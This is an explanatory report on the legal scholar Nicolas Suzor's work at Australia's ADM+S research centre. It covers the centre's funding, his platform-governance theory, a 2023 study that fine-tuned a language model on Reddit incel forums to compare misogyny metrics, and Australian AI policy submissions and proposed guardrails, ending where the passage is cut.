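# Nicolas Suzor's work in the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society

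## Suzor's role and the research centre

Nicolas Suzor is an Australian legal scholar who studies how public law and private rules govern the internet. Suzor is a professor in the Law School at Queensland University of Technology (QUT) in Brisbane and a chief investigator at the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (the Centre, or ADM+S). This national research centre began work in 2020 with money from the Australian Research Council (ARC), a federal research funder. Suzor's work there includes a study of misogyny in text written by AI systems, advice to Australian governments and inquiries on AI rules, and a theory, developed with the QUT legal scholar Henry Fraser, of who is legally at fault when an AI system causes harm. Nearly all of this work is joint, and the Centre is large, with most of its publications written by other people, so it matters who wrote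 each text.

### The Centre

The federal education minister, Dan Tehan, announced the Centre in 2019. UNSW Sydney (2019) put its total value at A$71.1 million. The government contributes A$31.8 million, and universities and outside partners supply the rest, much of it as staff time. RMIT University in Melbourne hosts the Centre. The director, Julian Thomas, works there, and the associate director, Jean Burgess, is at QUT.

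According to ADM+S's *Annual Report 2025*, the Centre formally began operations on 28 August 2020 and its research program runs for seven years. Its funding ends in 2027, according to UNSW Sydney's *ARC Automated Decision Making + Society*. Eight universities take part: RMIT, QUT, Monash, Swinburne, Melbourne, Queensland, Sydney and New South Wales. At the end of 2025 the Centre had 230 members, 95 of them students.

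According to its accounts, the Centre received A$7.28 million in cash in 2025, of which the ARC paid A$5.48 million, the universities A$1.16 million and the partner organisations A$0.64 million. It spent A$7.74 million, mostly on salaries, and held A$9.89 million at the end of the year. It also received A$5.25 million in kind, mainly the working hours of academics whom the universities already employ.

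Lawyers are a minority in the Centre, which divides its research into four programs (data, machines, institutions and people) and applies it to news and media, transport and mobility, health, and social services. Its twelve main projects include a national index of who can get online, a study of search engines, and a collection of the advertisements that Australians see on their phones. The institutions program covers law and regulation, along with courts, markets and technical standards.

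### One of 22 chief investigators

A chief investigator is one of the senior researchers named as responsible for an ARC-funded centre's research. The Centre's chief investigators lead projects and supervise doctoral students, and some sit on its committees. They share in running the Centre's research program, but the role does not give them authorship of other members' writing or a veto over it.

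The 2025 member list has 22 chief investigators. Suzor is one of four from QUT, with Burgess, Daniel Angus and Axel Bruns. His QUT profile, *Prof Nicolas Suzor*, lists the same title, a second post as chief investigator of QUT's Digital Media Research Centre, and degrees that include law and information technology.

The *Biography* page on Suzor's personal website describes Suzor as "one of the leaders" of the Centre, which is fair if it means one of the 22 chief investigators. A sixteen-member executive committee handles day-to-day strategy and budgets. In 2025 it included eleven chief investigators, but not Suzor.

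### Four terms

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of software to make decisions or to shape decisions that people make. The software may follow fixed rules or use machine learning, which means it works out its own rules from examples. A bank uses ADM when a program approves or refuses credit card applications, and also when a program only produces a score for a loan officer, since the officer will rarely ignore it.

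Most of the legal difficulty comes from the second half of that definition. In *Pintarich*, a 2018 case, a computer-generated letter from the tax office led a taxpayer to believe that a lump sum would settle a debt, including interest. A majority of the Full Federal Court held that there was no decision on the interest because no official had gone through the mental process of making one. A Centre project led by Jake Goldenfein of the University of Melbourne studies the same problem. *Automated informality*, ADM+S's summary of the project, starts from the premise that responsibility, authority and even what counts as a decision are now "fragmented and redistributed between humans, machines, and organisations".

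Platform governance covers the rules and practices online platforms use to control what users do, and the laws that control the platforms. For example, Instagram's own rules have long required users to be at least 13, and since December 2025 Australian law has required large social media platforms to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

Content moderation, a part of platform governance, means deciding which posts a platform removes, limits or leaves up. People do some of it, but software does much more. Moderation by software, such as a filter taking down a nude photograph on Facebook before any other user has seen it, is also automated decision-making.

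A language model is an AI system trained on text to generate text. It predicts which word fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. ChatGPT uses this process to draft, for example, a complaint to a landlord. The company must decide what the model should refuse to produce and how outsiders could check. Social media platforms mostly do not face this question, because the text they moderate comes from users rather than from their own product.

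### The argument of *Lawless*

Cambridge University Press published Suzor's best-known book, *Lawless: the secret rules that govern our digital lives*, in 2019, the year before the Centre opened. Its premise is that platforms govern their users. A company such as Facebook writes rules about speech and conduct, enforces them and settles the disputes that follow, for more people than any state has citizens. Someone who is excluded can lose a livelihood or a circle of friends. Yet the law treats the relationship as an ordinary consumer contract, and the terms of service usually let the company change the rules when it likes and remove almost anything or anyone. Few users can state the rules of a site they visit daily, and the companies disclose little about how they enforce them. Platforms therefore have plenty of rules but lack the rule of law, in the sense that those with power over others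 should have to use it predictably and answer for it. Suzor concludes that something like constitutional limits should bind the platforms.

"Digital constitutionalism", an article from the year before, sets out more clearly what such limits would contain. It is one of several articles on the subject in the publication list at QUT's *Professor Nicolas Suzor*. In it, Suzor proposes judging platforms by whether users have meaningfully consented to the rules, whether the rules are public, stable and equally applied to everyone, and whether enforcement is fair. The terms of service of fourteen major platforms did badly against these standards. A 2019 article he wrote with Sarah Myers West, Andrew Quodling and Jillian York deals more narrowly with transparency in content moderation.

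The comparison with a state may go too far, because a state can imprison people and is hard to leave, whereas a platform can only shut them out and has a legitimate interest in choosing what to carry. But many users cannot easily leave a platform, because their customers or relatives stay behind. Much of what Suzor asks for also concerns procedure. For example, a platform can keep a strict rule against nudity and still publish that rule, apply it evenly, and give reasons and an appeal to the person whose photograph it removes. The theory is weaker on what the rules should say, because international human rights norms protect free expression but also protect people from abuse, and they do not settle every case in which the two conflict.

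### The Oversight Board and Google

Suzor is a member of the Oversight Board, which hears appeals and applies international human rights norms to make binding decisions about what Meta's Facebook and Instagram should allow or remove. The Centre's profile, *Nicolas Suzor*, lists this role alongside Suzor's academic positions. Suzor joined in 2020 as one of the first members, and says that an independent trust governs the Board and that Facebook funds it but has no continuing power to interfere with its work. Members keep the Board's proceedings confidential. Suzor also says that nobody may interfere with the research or its publication.

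The Centre's 20 partner organisations include Google Australia, the telecommunications company Telstra, the public broadcaster ABC, the Australian Red Cross and AlgorithmWatch, a German group that scrutinises automated systems. In its financial statement, the Centre reports all partners' cash as a single figure, which was about 9 per cent of income in 2025. Suzor says that he has consulted for Facebook and Google without pay, apart from travel expenses, and that his policy is to refuse money from any source that restricts publication.

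### Projects and publications that name Suzor

Suzor is on the team list of one of the Centre's twelve main projects, the Regulatory Project. Its 21 members study how automated systems strain legal ideas such as procedural fairness and responsibility, and which new regulatory methods work. The project is also the Centre's point of contact for governments that want legal advice on AI. According to its 2025 progress report, Goldenfein led interviews with Victorian public servants about buying AI, and Kimberlee Weatherall of the University of Sydney worked with Fraser on how responsibility spreads along supply chains. That account does not name Suzor, and his membership of the project is not evidence that he contributed to this work.

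A second project, QUT's *Regulating Inequality on Digital Platforms*, is more clearly Suzor's own because it is funded by his Future Fellowship, a personal ARC grant for mid-career researchers. QUT describes the project as integrated with the Centre. The team includes Laura Vodden, a data scientist who works on machine learning and statistics; Suzy Wood, an intellectual property lawyer; and Lucinda Nelson, a doctoral researcher who studies how social media platforms can deal with misogyny.

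The main texts and talks from the Centre years that carry Suzor's name, apart from the misogyny study, are these:

- A 2024 submission to the parliamentary Joint Select Committee on Social Media and Australian Society, on the place of social media in Australian life. APO, an online archive of policy research, lists Suzor among ten authors; the others are Weatherall, Goldenfein, Christine Parker, Timothy Graham, Zahra Stardust, Lauren Hayden, Christopher O'Neill, Silvia Montaña-Niño and Ariadna Matamoros Fernandez.
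- "Locating fault for AI harms", a 2025 article with Fraser in the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology*, which sets out the theory of legal fault.
- A 2025 article with Ramon Lobato, Kylie Pappalardo and Alexa Scarlata in the *International Journal of Cultural Policy*, on the cultural cost when some people cannot afford streamed film and television.
- "From platform governance to generative AI", a keynote on concepts, methods and data for studying how technology is governed, at the University of Bremen on 3 June 2025.
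- "Beyond toxicity", a talk with Nelson at the same Bremen symposium.
- "Misinformation, generative AI and the alignment delusion", an online keynote on 18 September 2025 at a forum of DIGI, the Australian digital industry's association.
- A presentation at the Digital Law Annual Symposium at Monash University on 14 November 2025.

The Centre's annual report for 2025 lists 125 journal articles, including one by Suzor, the article with Fraser. The streaming article appears elsewhere in the report. Suzor is not named as an author of any of the inquiry submissions the Centre lists for that year. Most of Suzor's policy work came earlier, and some of it was outside the Centre. In 2024, for example, Suzor was a member of the AI Expert Group, a temporary panel that advised the federal government.

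The titles show a change of subject. Suzor's articles from 2018 and 2019 are about how platforms handle what people post, and include a joint article on gender-based violence online and the human rights responsibilities of social media companies. By 2025 the keynotes are about generative AI, systems that produce text or images. The misogyny study belongs to this later work. It looks at how to recognise contempt for women in the output of language models when no single word reveals it, a problem familiar from content moderation.

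## Measuring misogyny in the output of language models

The misogyny study grew out of earlier research on Reddit, a site made up of discussion forums called subreddits. Volunteers moderate each forum and write its rules, and the company enforces further rules across the whole site. In *Incels on Reddit*, Gillett and Suzor (2021) examined how four forums responded when Reddit pressed them to change. The journal *First Monday* published the full article in 2022. Rosalie Gillett also worked at QUT and the Centre.

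Incels, short for "involuntary celibates", are an online subculture of men who blame women for their lack of sexual and romantic relationships. Three of the four forums, including r/Incels, were incel forums that Reddit eventually banned. In the fourth, r/ForeverAlone, people discuss loneliness and failed relationships, but most do not call themselves incels.

When Reddit threatened the incel forums, the forums' moderators worked harder to keep critics out. Members denied that they were hurting anyone, attacked the people who complained, and described the forums as support groups for bullied men. Some forums obeyed the letter of Reddit's rules, but the hostility continued. r/ForeverAlone covered similar topics and shared some of the same subscribers, but its moderators deleted hostile posts, banned the people who wrote them, and made the limits clear. This allowed other members to dispute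 hateful claims.

Gillett and Suzor concluded that the threat of a ban would rarely change a forum's culture, and that Reddit needed to support moderators willing to do this work. That complicates Suzor's idea that platforms govern their users, because clear site-wide rules achieve little where volunteer moderators share the hostility. The results of Reddit's 2018 "quarantine" of another forum, r/TheRedPill, fit Gillett and Suzor's argument. Reddit put a warning screen in front of the forum and removed it from search results. Chandrasekharan, Jhaver and colleagues (2020) found in *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* that the flow of new users fell by 79.5 per cent, while the level of misogynistic language hardly changed.

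### The 2023 experiment

In December 2023, Aaron Snoswell, Lucinda Nelson, Hao Xue, Flora Salim, Suzor and Jean Burgess used the contrast between r/Incels and r/ForeverAlone to test a measure of misogyny in generated text. They reasoned in *Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* that a model trained on the more misogynistic forum should write more misogynistic text, and that a good measure should detect the difference.

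The team questioned how well misogyny could be detected by toxicity classifiers, software that scores how likely a text is to be rude, hateful or abusive. Researchers routinely used one, Perspective API from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, to check language models. The team followed the philosopher Kate Manne in defining misogyny as the enforcement of patriarchy. People can do this in civil language, so a classifier that looks for rudeness could miss it.

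From a public archive, the team collected 42,146 posts from r/Incels and 104,726 from r/ForeverAlone. After they removed near-duplicates and posts under 100 characters, 16,204 posts from r/Incels and 51,167 from r/ForeverAlone remained. They used 70 per cent of each set for training.

They then fine-tuned two copies of Pythia, an openly available language model, using the version with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller body of text, so that its predictions shift towards that text. Each copy went through one forum's training posts five times. The first attempt with r/Incels failed because two posts contained a screech, "REEE", thousands of characters long, and the model learned to start every answer with the letter E. The team cut both screeches to 20 characters and trained again.

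The two copies and the original model then completed sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard test collection. Each model generated 25 completions of up to 20 tokens (words or word fragments) for every opening.

The team scored the completions with two tools. One was Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. The team used it instead of Perspective because they could not get Jigsaw to raise Perspective's free limit of one query per second. On the same test collection, the two classifiers' toxicity scores had a correlation of 0.86, so the substitution is reasonable for the overall score. For "severe toxicity", however, the correlation was only 0.42.

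The other tool was a word list that Tracie Farrell and colleagues built in 2019 to study misogynistic forums. It has about 1,300 terms in nine categories, including hostility, belittling, sexual violence, racism and homophobia. A completion counted as misogynistic if it contained any of these terms.

### Two ways of adding up the scores

The team summarised Detoxify's scores in two ways. Expected maximum likelihood (EML) takes the worst score among a prompt's 25 completions and averages those worst scores over all prompts. Binary classifier frequency (BCF) is the share of all completions that score above 0.5. If s(p, i) is the score of completion i for prompt p, and there are N prompts, then:

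EML = (1/N) × the sum over all prompts p of the largest s(p, i)

BCF = (number of completions with s(p, i) > 0.5) / (25 × N)

Both appear as percentages, and lower is better. They can rank two models in opposite orders, as these invented scores for two prompts and four completions per prompt show:

| | Scores, prompt 1 | Scores, prompt 2 | EML | BCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 90 | 25 |
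| Model B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 50 | 50 |

Model A writes one toxic completion for every prompt, so its worst case is always bad. Model B writes twice as many toxic completions in total, but all for the same prompt. A scores worse on EML, and B scores worse on BCF.

The real results conflicted in the same way:

| Model | Detoxify EML | Detoxify BCF | Word list BCF |
|---|---|---|---|
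| Original Pythia | 49.35 | 6.65 | 5.72 |
| Trained on r/Incels | 35.05 | 12.03 | 9.40 |
| Trained on r/ForeverAlone | 76.71 | 9.08 | 5.50 |

An appendix to the paper gives the Incels model's EML as 32.05, which leaves the order unchanged. Training on r/Incels made the model less toxic as measured by EML, while training on r/ForeverAlone made it much more toxic. Both forums made the model worse as measured by BCF, and r/Incels had the larger effect.

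There is a possible reason for this in the published figures. About three in every 25 completions from the Incels model scored above 0.5, but at least three in ten prompts must have produced none, because otherwise the EML would be above 35. The model's toxic completions were therefore concentrated on some of the prompts, as model B's are, while the ForeverAlone model's were fewer and less concentrated.

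### How far the results support the conclusion

Snoswell and colleagues conclude that the word list could meaningfully distinguish the two fine-tuned models but Detoxify could not. The claim about Detoxify is too strong. Its BCF rates the Incels model worse than the ForeverAlone model, as expected, and the gap of about three percentage points is many times the margin of error. The failure lies in EML, another standard summary of the same scores, which ranks the models in the opposite order. A developer who looked only at EML would have concluded that training on r/Incels had improved the model.

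The word list separated the models more sharply. It flagged 71 per cent more completions from the Incels model than from the ForeverAlone model, while Detoxify flagged 32 per cent more. But the paper reports only a frequency for the word list, not a worst-case figure. If incel vocabulary also clusters in responses to certain prompts, a worst-case word-list score might have reversed the order too.

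The measure is also somewhat circular, because Farrell and colleagues designed the list for forums like r/Incels, and a model that has learned the forum's slang will easily produce terms on it. A racist term is enough to count a completion as misogynistic, even if the text never mentions women. The original Pythia used more terms from the physical and sexual violence categories than the Incels model did. The largest gap between the two fine-tuned models was in the "stoicism" category, at 1.67 against 0.16 per cent.

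The team called the results preliminary and said that they had not yet done a rigorous qualitative analysis of what the models wrote. This matters more than the missing Perspective scores, because the evidence that the Incels model was more misogynistic comes from Gillett and Suzor's reading of the forums rather than the output. The ForeverAlone model also trained on about three times as many posts as the Incels model, so the attitudes in the training data were not the only difference between the two.

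Chandrasekharan and colleagues partially checked the word list. One of them read 100 random posts from r/TheRedPill that contained at least one listed term and judged 87 of them misogynistic. This measures the list's precision, the share of flagged posts that are misogynistic. The check did not cover unflagged posts, so it does not measure how many misogynistic posts the list missed. If most posts on the forum were misogynistic, posts chosen without the list could also have scored highly.

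Precision also falls when misogynistic texts are rare, because false alarms then make up more of what a model flags. *MISO-BR* (2026), which presents a collection of Brazilian Portuguese posts for misogyny detection, gives the example of a model whose precision would fall from 0.84 on an evenly split test to about 0.22 if only 5 per cent of posts were misogynistic. The share of misogynistic text in ordinary chatbot output is probably closer to that 5 per cent than to the share in r/TheRedPill.

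In the paper, the researchers promised a follow-up with the missing analysis. The research was part of a Centre project on removing harmful tendencies from a base model before other developers build on it. The ADM+S page *The Toxicity Scalpel* now lists the project as completed, with the 2023 paper as its only publication.

### Suzor and Nelson's later work

In *Measuring misogyny*, Nelson and Suzor (2024) went on to question whether anyone should score misogyny one text at a time. They collected more than two million tweets about the 2022 defamation trial between the actors Johnny Depp and Amber Heard, sorted them by topic and read random samples. People criticised Heard both for crying too much and for smiling. They complained that she lacked evidence of her injuries, and they found it suspicious that she had recorded Depp's behaviour. These contradictory demands rarely appeared in the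 same tweet or even the same thread, so the pattern was visible only across many tweets.

The findings are preliminary, but the objection also applies to the 2023 experiment. Detoxify and the word list both checked fragments of at most 20 tokens in isolation. A language model's answers could show a double standard against women across thousands of responses, even if neither tool would flag any single one.

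The other line of work replaces the classifier with a general-purpose language model. In *GPT4 v the Oversight Board*, Suzor and Nelson (2024) gave Meta's hate speech policy to OpenAI's GPT-4 and asked the model to decide cases that the Oversight Board had already decided. They wanted both a verdict and reasons that a person could check. They report on the project's website that the method approximated the Board's result in 13 of 15 cases.

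The site also gives results for four models from 2024. When each model reasoned through a case once, accuracy on the Board's cases ranged from 0.72 to 0.88. Another test used 20 examples that Perspective had misclassified. Ten were counterspeech (replies that oppose hate) that it had wrongly flagged, and ten were politely worded hateful posts that it had missed. Accuracy on this test ranged from 0.78 to 0.93. Using a mix of eight "experts" instead of a single pass improved accuracy on both tests for three of the models, but reduced it on both for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model on a single pass.

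These numbers are encouraging but probably overstate how well the models perform. Suzor and Nelson refined their prompts on the same Board decisions that they used to measure success, and the models' training data may have included the published decisions. They also had no access to the original posts. According to *Existing 'toxicity' metrics and content moderators*, a page on the same site, they worked from the Board's summaries, which sometimes mention only the parts of a post that the Board thought important. The test treats the judgment of the Board, on which Suzor sits, as correct. With 15 cases, one changed verdict moves the result by nearly seven percentage points.

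Platforms are already turning to AI for moderation without waiting for better tests. Bernard reports in *Researchers Explore the Use of LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) that Meta announced in January 2025 that it was using language models for second opinions on some content, and that TikTok said in August that it would lay off moderators in favour of AI systems.

### Measurement in 2025 and 2026

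Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Jigsaw had retrained Perspective without telling users which version they were getting. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way. The rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in a well-known benchmark. The review found that Perspective systematically misses hate that a reader needs background knowledge to recognise. This finding supports the 2023 paper's argument more broadly than that paper's own experiment does.

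Researchers still use generic scores to study incel forums. Bertani, Ratkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *The Radicalization Pipeline*, followed 195 active members of r/Incels across Reddit and found that their Perspective scores rose after they joined. A separate classifier detected an increase in hate speech in their posts but a decrease in their comments, so the findings depended on the measure, as they had in 2023.

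*A Dataset for Misogyny Detection in Polish Social Media* (Gajewska, 2026) is the most direct recent test of whether general detectors can find misogyny. Gajewska trained classifiers on harmful posts of all kinds and tested them on Facebook comments about a female celebrity. She measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only when a classifier catches most of what it should and raises few false alarms. One classifier's F1 fell from 0.875 on general harmful language to 0.568 on misogyny. When she trained the same classifier on 693 comments from the misogyny collection, it reached 0.753. A model already trained on broader safety data scored 0.686 without training on any of those comments. The test set had only 174 comments, all about one controversy, but the result supports the 2023 paper's central claim and suggests that broader safety training closes part of the gap.

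Many evaluators now use a language model as the judge. *TriEval* (2026), a set of tests for bias, toxicity and truthfulness, does this to avoid depending on an outside service that can change between versions. The difficulty is choosing the judge. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) ran more than 1.3 million artificial sentences through seven moderation systems, including Perspective and several language models, and found that identical sentences received markedly different hate speech scores. The differences were largest for certain demographic groups. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) recommends checking each judge against people again whenever the model, the prompt or the task changes. When Gajewska used two language models to label her comments, she checked them against an expert, who agreed with one on 79 of 100 comments and with the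 other on 73.

Researchers can also question a model directly. *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) counted how often German-language models agreed with sexist statements or disagreed with anti-sexist ones. Scores were low overall and highest in models that probably lacked safety training. Pythia also had no safety training, so the 2023 percentages are a poor guide to how today's chatbots write. But a model that rejects a sexist statement when asked about it may still write a story or a job reference that relies on the same assumption.

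All of these methods depend on someone deciding what counts as misogyny. *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (2026) argues that existing labelling schemes miss how women experience misogyny online. The paper offers guidelines based on psychological research, and annotators who used them reached an agreement of 0.68, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

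## Submissions to Australian inquiries and the advice on mandatory AI rules

Between 2023 and 2025 the Australian government considered making companies test high-risk AI systems before release, then decided to rely on existing laws. Throughout that debate, the Centre's researchers made submissions (written responses to government consultations or parliamentary inquiries). These usually include a note that not every author agrees with every recommendation. Suzor is listed as an author on only one of the five submissions discussed here, the one on social media. In the debate on AI rules he was a government adviser.

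### What the law should target

In June 2023 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources asked the public how to regulate AI. It suggested a risk-based approach, with heavier duties for systems that could do more harm. Weatherall, Bednarz and colleagues (2023) gave this approach qualified support in *ADM+S submission to the Safe and responsible AI in Australia discussion paper*. Suzor is not among the 28 authors, who include Fraser and three members of the misogyny team (Snoswell, Salim and Burgess).

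They mainly objected to a law that applies only to AI. They wanted rules for "categories of activities, behaviours, decisions or outcomes", whatever the technology. If only AI carries extra duties, a company has a reason to use a cruder program, or to argue that its program is not AI. Experience with a New South Wales government framework suggested that organisations do make that argument. A product that combines AI with ordinary software could also fall under two sets of rules.

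Their best example was Robodebt, a government scheme that used automated calculations to demand money from welfare recipients, many of whom owed nothing. The software was basic and decades old, so a law on AI would not have covered it. Weatherall, Bello y Villarino and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Parliamentary Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Inquiry*, added another example. The government has long scored jobseekers on their risk of long-term unemployment. It first used a standard statistical formula, and they understood that it had more recently used machine learning. Jobseekers cannot see how either version works, and both affect the help they get. This October 2024 submission has nine authors, not including Suzor.

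Generative AI is harder to regulate because one model can have many uses, such as writing advertisements, answering questions about medicines and ranking job applicants. Rules about activities suit each of these uses. A law on medical advice, for example, can apply to a chatbot as well as a doctor. But such rules may not apply to the company that trained the model, and that company may know nothing about the patient or the job applicant. In their 2023 submission, Weatherall and colleagues recognised that this company may be the only one able to fix certain faults, such as bias.

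The developer cannot foresee everything either, because other people can train its model further, as the misogyny team did with Pythia. The 2023 submission concluded that nobody in the AI value chain, from data suppliers to the final user, has enough information or capacity to manage all the risks. It called for a way to collect reports of harm from users and pass them to whoever could act.

A law could treat training and releasing a general-purpose model as an activity in its own right, but it would still have to define the technology to establish which models count. The authors themselves defined such a model as one that is trained on broad data and that people can adapt to many tasks. They also acknowledged that "automated decision-making" does not cover everything generative AI can do to people. Their principle therefore works well for decisions about individuals, where the harm is much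 the same whatever the software, but the law also needs to place some duties on developers of general-purpose models.

The authors had other doubts about the government's approach. The department described low-risk systems as those with limited, reversible or brief effects. A wrongly stopped welfare payment is reversible, but the person may lose their home before it resumes. The department also wanted people to oversee riskier systems. The authors replied that having a person approve a computer's recommendation does not necessarily improve it and may draw attention away from faults in the software.

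Above all, they asked what would happen to a company that ignored a risk. Under federal law, people with a discrimination or privacy complaint must first go to a regulator, which usually tries to mediate. Mediation may help the person who complained, but it sets no precedent and can leave the faulty system in use. When a system causes many small losses, regulators may dismiss each complaint as too minor. The authors wanted more class actions, individual rights to sue, and rights for advocacy groups to bring cases.

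The consultation drew 510 submissions. Nickels (2023), in *ADM+S acknowledged for contribution to Commonwealth Governments' discussion paper*, reported that the industry minister, Ed Husic, singled out the Centre's list of laws that needed updating, which included administrative, copyright and privacy law. Most technology companies preferred changes to existing laws, while consumer and human rights groups wanted new ones. In January 2024 the government accepted that existing laws did not adequately prevent harm from AI before it occurred, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Regulating the AI Industry in Australia*. The government said it would consider mandatory duties for high-risk systems. Those duties would apply only to AI, contrary to the submission's main advice.

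### The Senate inquiry on adopting AI

Weatherall, Angus and colleagues (2024) took up the same problems in May 2024 in *ADM+S Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*. Suzor is again not among the 16 authors. They wrote it as OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model people could talk to aloud. They argued that AI was becoming a consumer product and that many people would use it only because companies had built it into their phones and social media.

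The guarantees in Australian consumer law seemed to cover the company that sells an app but not the developer of the AI model inside it. The authors also pointed out that many overseas cases against AI companies relied on consumer and privacy rights that Australians did not have. Governments had discussed similar rights for years, but reform had been "extremely slow".

They recommended duties that apply during design and continue after release, because AI can harm people faster and in greater numbers than individual lawsuits can remedy. They also wanted collective legal action for small but widespread harms, and better access to platforms' data for independent researchers.

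The Senate committee reported on 27 November 2024 with 13 recommendations. Two Liberal National Party senators dissented, according to Cyber Daily's *Select Committee on Adopting AI makes 13 key recommendations* (2024). The majority recommended a new Act for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. It wanted general principles to define high risk, with a list of examples that the government could add to. The list would include all general-purpose models, such as large language models.

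The new Act is consistent with the Centre's argument for duties that apply before harm occurs. The treatment of general-purpose models departs from the 2023 argument, because a model would count as high-risk before anyone had used it. The committee's reasons included the models' wide range of possible uses, secrecy about their training data and the use of copyrighted work without permission. The committee was also annoyed that Amazon, Meta and Google had avoided many of its questions.

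The committee added that firms able to build such models could afford to comply. That is true of those three companies, but it is less clear for the research groups that release open models such as Pythia.

### The social media submission that names Suzor

A committee of both houses of Parliament examined social media in 2024. Meese, Albarrán-Torres and colleagues (2024) sent it *ADM+S Submission to The Joint Select Committee on Social Media* in June. James Meese of RMIT led the work, and Suzor is one of 17 contributing authors. (The shorter author list in the APO archive is incomplete.) The submission does not show who wrote which part. It credits much of its research to other members of the centre by name, and its footnotes do not mention Suzor, so readers cannot safely attribute any passage to him.

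The government was considering a minimum age of 16 for social media. The authors doubted that software could enforce it by estimating people's ages from their faces. Zahra Stardust, a research fellow at the Centre, led a test of one common tool on 10,139 images. It was most accurate for faces in the "Caucasian" category and least accurate for those in the "African" category. It generally judged people aged 26 and over to be younger than they were, sometimes by as much as 40 years. This is good evidence against relying on face scans, but it does not apply to checks of identity documents. The authors objected to those checks because of privacy and because some people have no documents.

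The authors also criticised the News Media Bargaining Code for assuming that platforms need news. The code allows the government to make platforms negotiate payments to news companies. Google seemed to value news, but Meta had lost interest and had already removed it from Facebook in Canada during a similar dispute. The authors expected Meta to do the same in Australia if the government forced it to negotiate. They suggested that the government would need a different law if it wanted platforms to carry Australian news.

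Their evidence on advertising came from the Australian Ad Observatory, a Centre project in which 1,909 volunteers installed a browser plug-in that recorded the advertisements they saw on Facebook. The project collected more than 328,000 different advertisements. Researchers found over a hundred scams that used doctored photographs of celebrities, as well as advertisements for an offshore casino that cannot legally operate in Australia. Facebook's policies also prohibited the casino advertisements. The authors wanted the communications regulator to have the power to order platforms to remove unlawful advertising, as in the European Union.

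These findings support Suzor's earlier complaint that people can learn little about what a platform enforces from its published rules. Outsiders could check enforcement only because volunteers shared what appeared on their screens.

The committee made 12 recommendations in its final report. According to the Parliament of Australia's *List of recommendations*, they included a legal duty of care towards users, mandatory data access for independent researchers, and a complaints process with a right of appeal. Suzor had proposed a similar complaints process for platforms before the Centre opened, but this does not show that he influenced the committee, which received 220 submissions.

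Although none of the recommendations supported a minimum age, as FST Media's *Joint committee stops short of recommending social media age ban* noted, Parliament legislated for one.

### The AI Expert Group

Suzor's direct role in AI policy began in early 2024, when Husic appointed him to the AI Expert Group. The group had 12 members and first met on 2 February 2024, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* (2024). The members included Weatherall, Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne, the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the former human rights commissioner Ed Santow, and Bronwyn Fox, the chief scientist of the national research agency CSIRO.

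The department asked the group how to define high-risk AI, what duties to impose on it, and which legal mechanisms to use. The group's term was to end on 30 June 2024, but the government extended it to the end of September, as reported in InnovationAus' *Australia proposes mandatory guardrails for AI*. Industry bodies, including the Tech Council of Australia, attended as observers.

The result was a government proposals paper in September 2024. ADM+S's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* (2024) describes the group both as assisting the department with the paper and as having led its development. Neither description includes what individual members advised. The article quotes Weatherall, who welcomed the paper, but not Suzor. Members could take public positions, as Weatherall did when she led the May 2024 submission while in the group, but the paper is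 not evidence that Suzor supported any particular proposal in it.

### The ten guardrails

The paper proposed ten mandatory guardrails, or binding duties, for organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI. They would have had to:

1. publish how they assign responsibility for AI and plan to comply with the rules
2. identify and reduce risks
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data
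4. test models and monitor them once in use
5. make sure that a person can oversee the system and intervene
6. tell people when AI makes decisions, interacts with them or generates content
7. let affected people challenge a system's use or results
8. share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain
9. keep records so that outsiders can check compliance
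10. carry out assessments to certify that they comply.

For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants, built on another firm's language model, would have to test the software and tell applicants about it. Rejected applicants could challenge the result. The model's developer would have to give the company the information it needed to manage the risks, which would partly solve the information problem that Weatherall and colleagues described in 2023.

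The duty to test leaves developers a lot of discretion, because the result can depend on which measure they choose, as it did in the misogyny experiment. A developer could report whichever measure makes its model look best.

The paper proposed principles for judging high risk. They covered harm to human rights, physical or mental health, a person's legal position, groups, and society, the economy or the environment, along with how severe and widespread the harm could be. The paper also asked whether a fixed list of uses would work better, and whether the guardrails should apply to general-purpose models.

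The government could add the guardrails to existing laws one field at a time, pass a framework law that set common rules and amended existing laws to match, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy. The Senate committee chose the AI Act. It rejected the field-by-field route because that would worsen existing gaps and inconsistencies, and it feared that Parliament would miss some rights while dealing with others.

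Researchers from the Centre also wanted an Act. In *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024) argued that most Australian laws deal with harm after someone has broken them and do not explicitly require organisations to prevent it. They proposed letting the government update the details without a new Act each time, and having a central AI body keep the rules current and impose them on government agencies. Suzor is not among the 13 authors listed in APO's entry for the submission.

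This support for an AI Act is in partial tension with the Centre's 2023 position, although the two submissions share only some authors. An AI Act would not cover another scheme like Robodebt if the scheme's software were too simple to count as AI. The argument for an Act is that it could be passed soon, while the other laws waited for reform. The 2024 submission called the guardrails an important step but not a complete answer.

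### The reversal of December 2025

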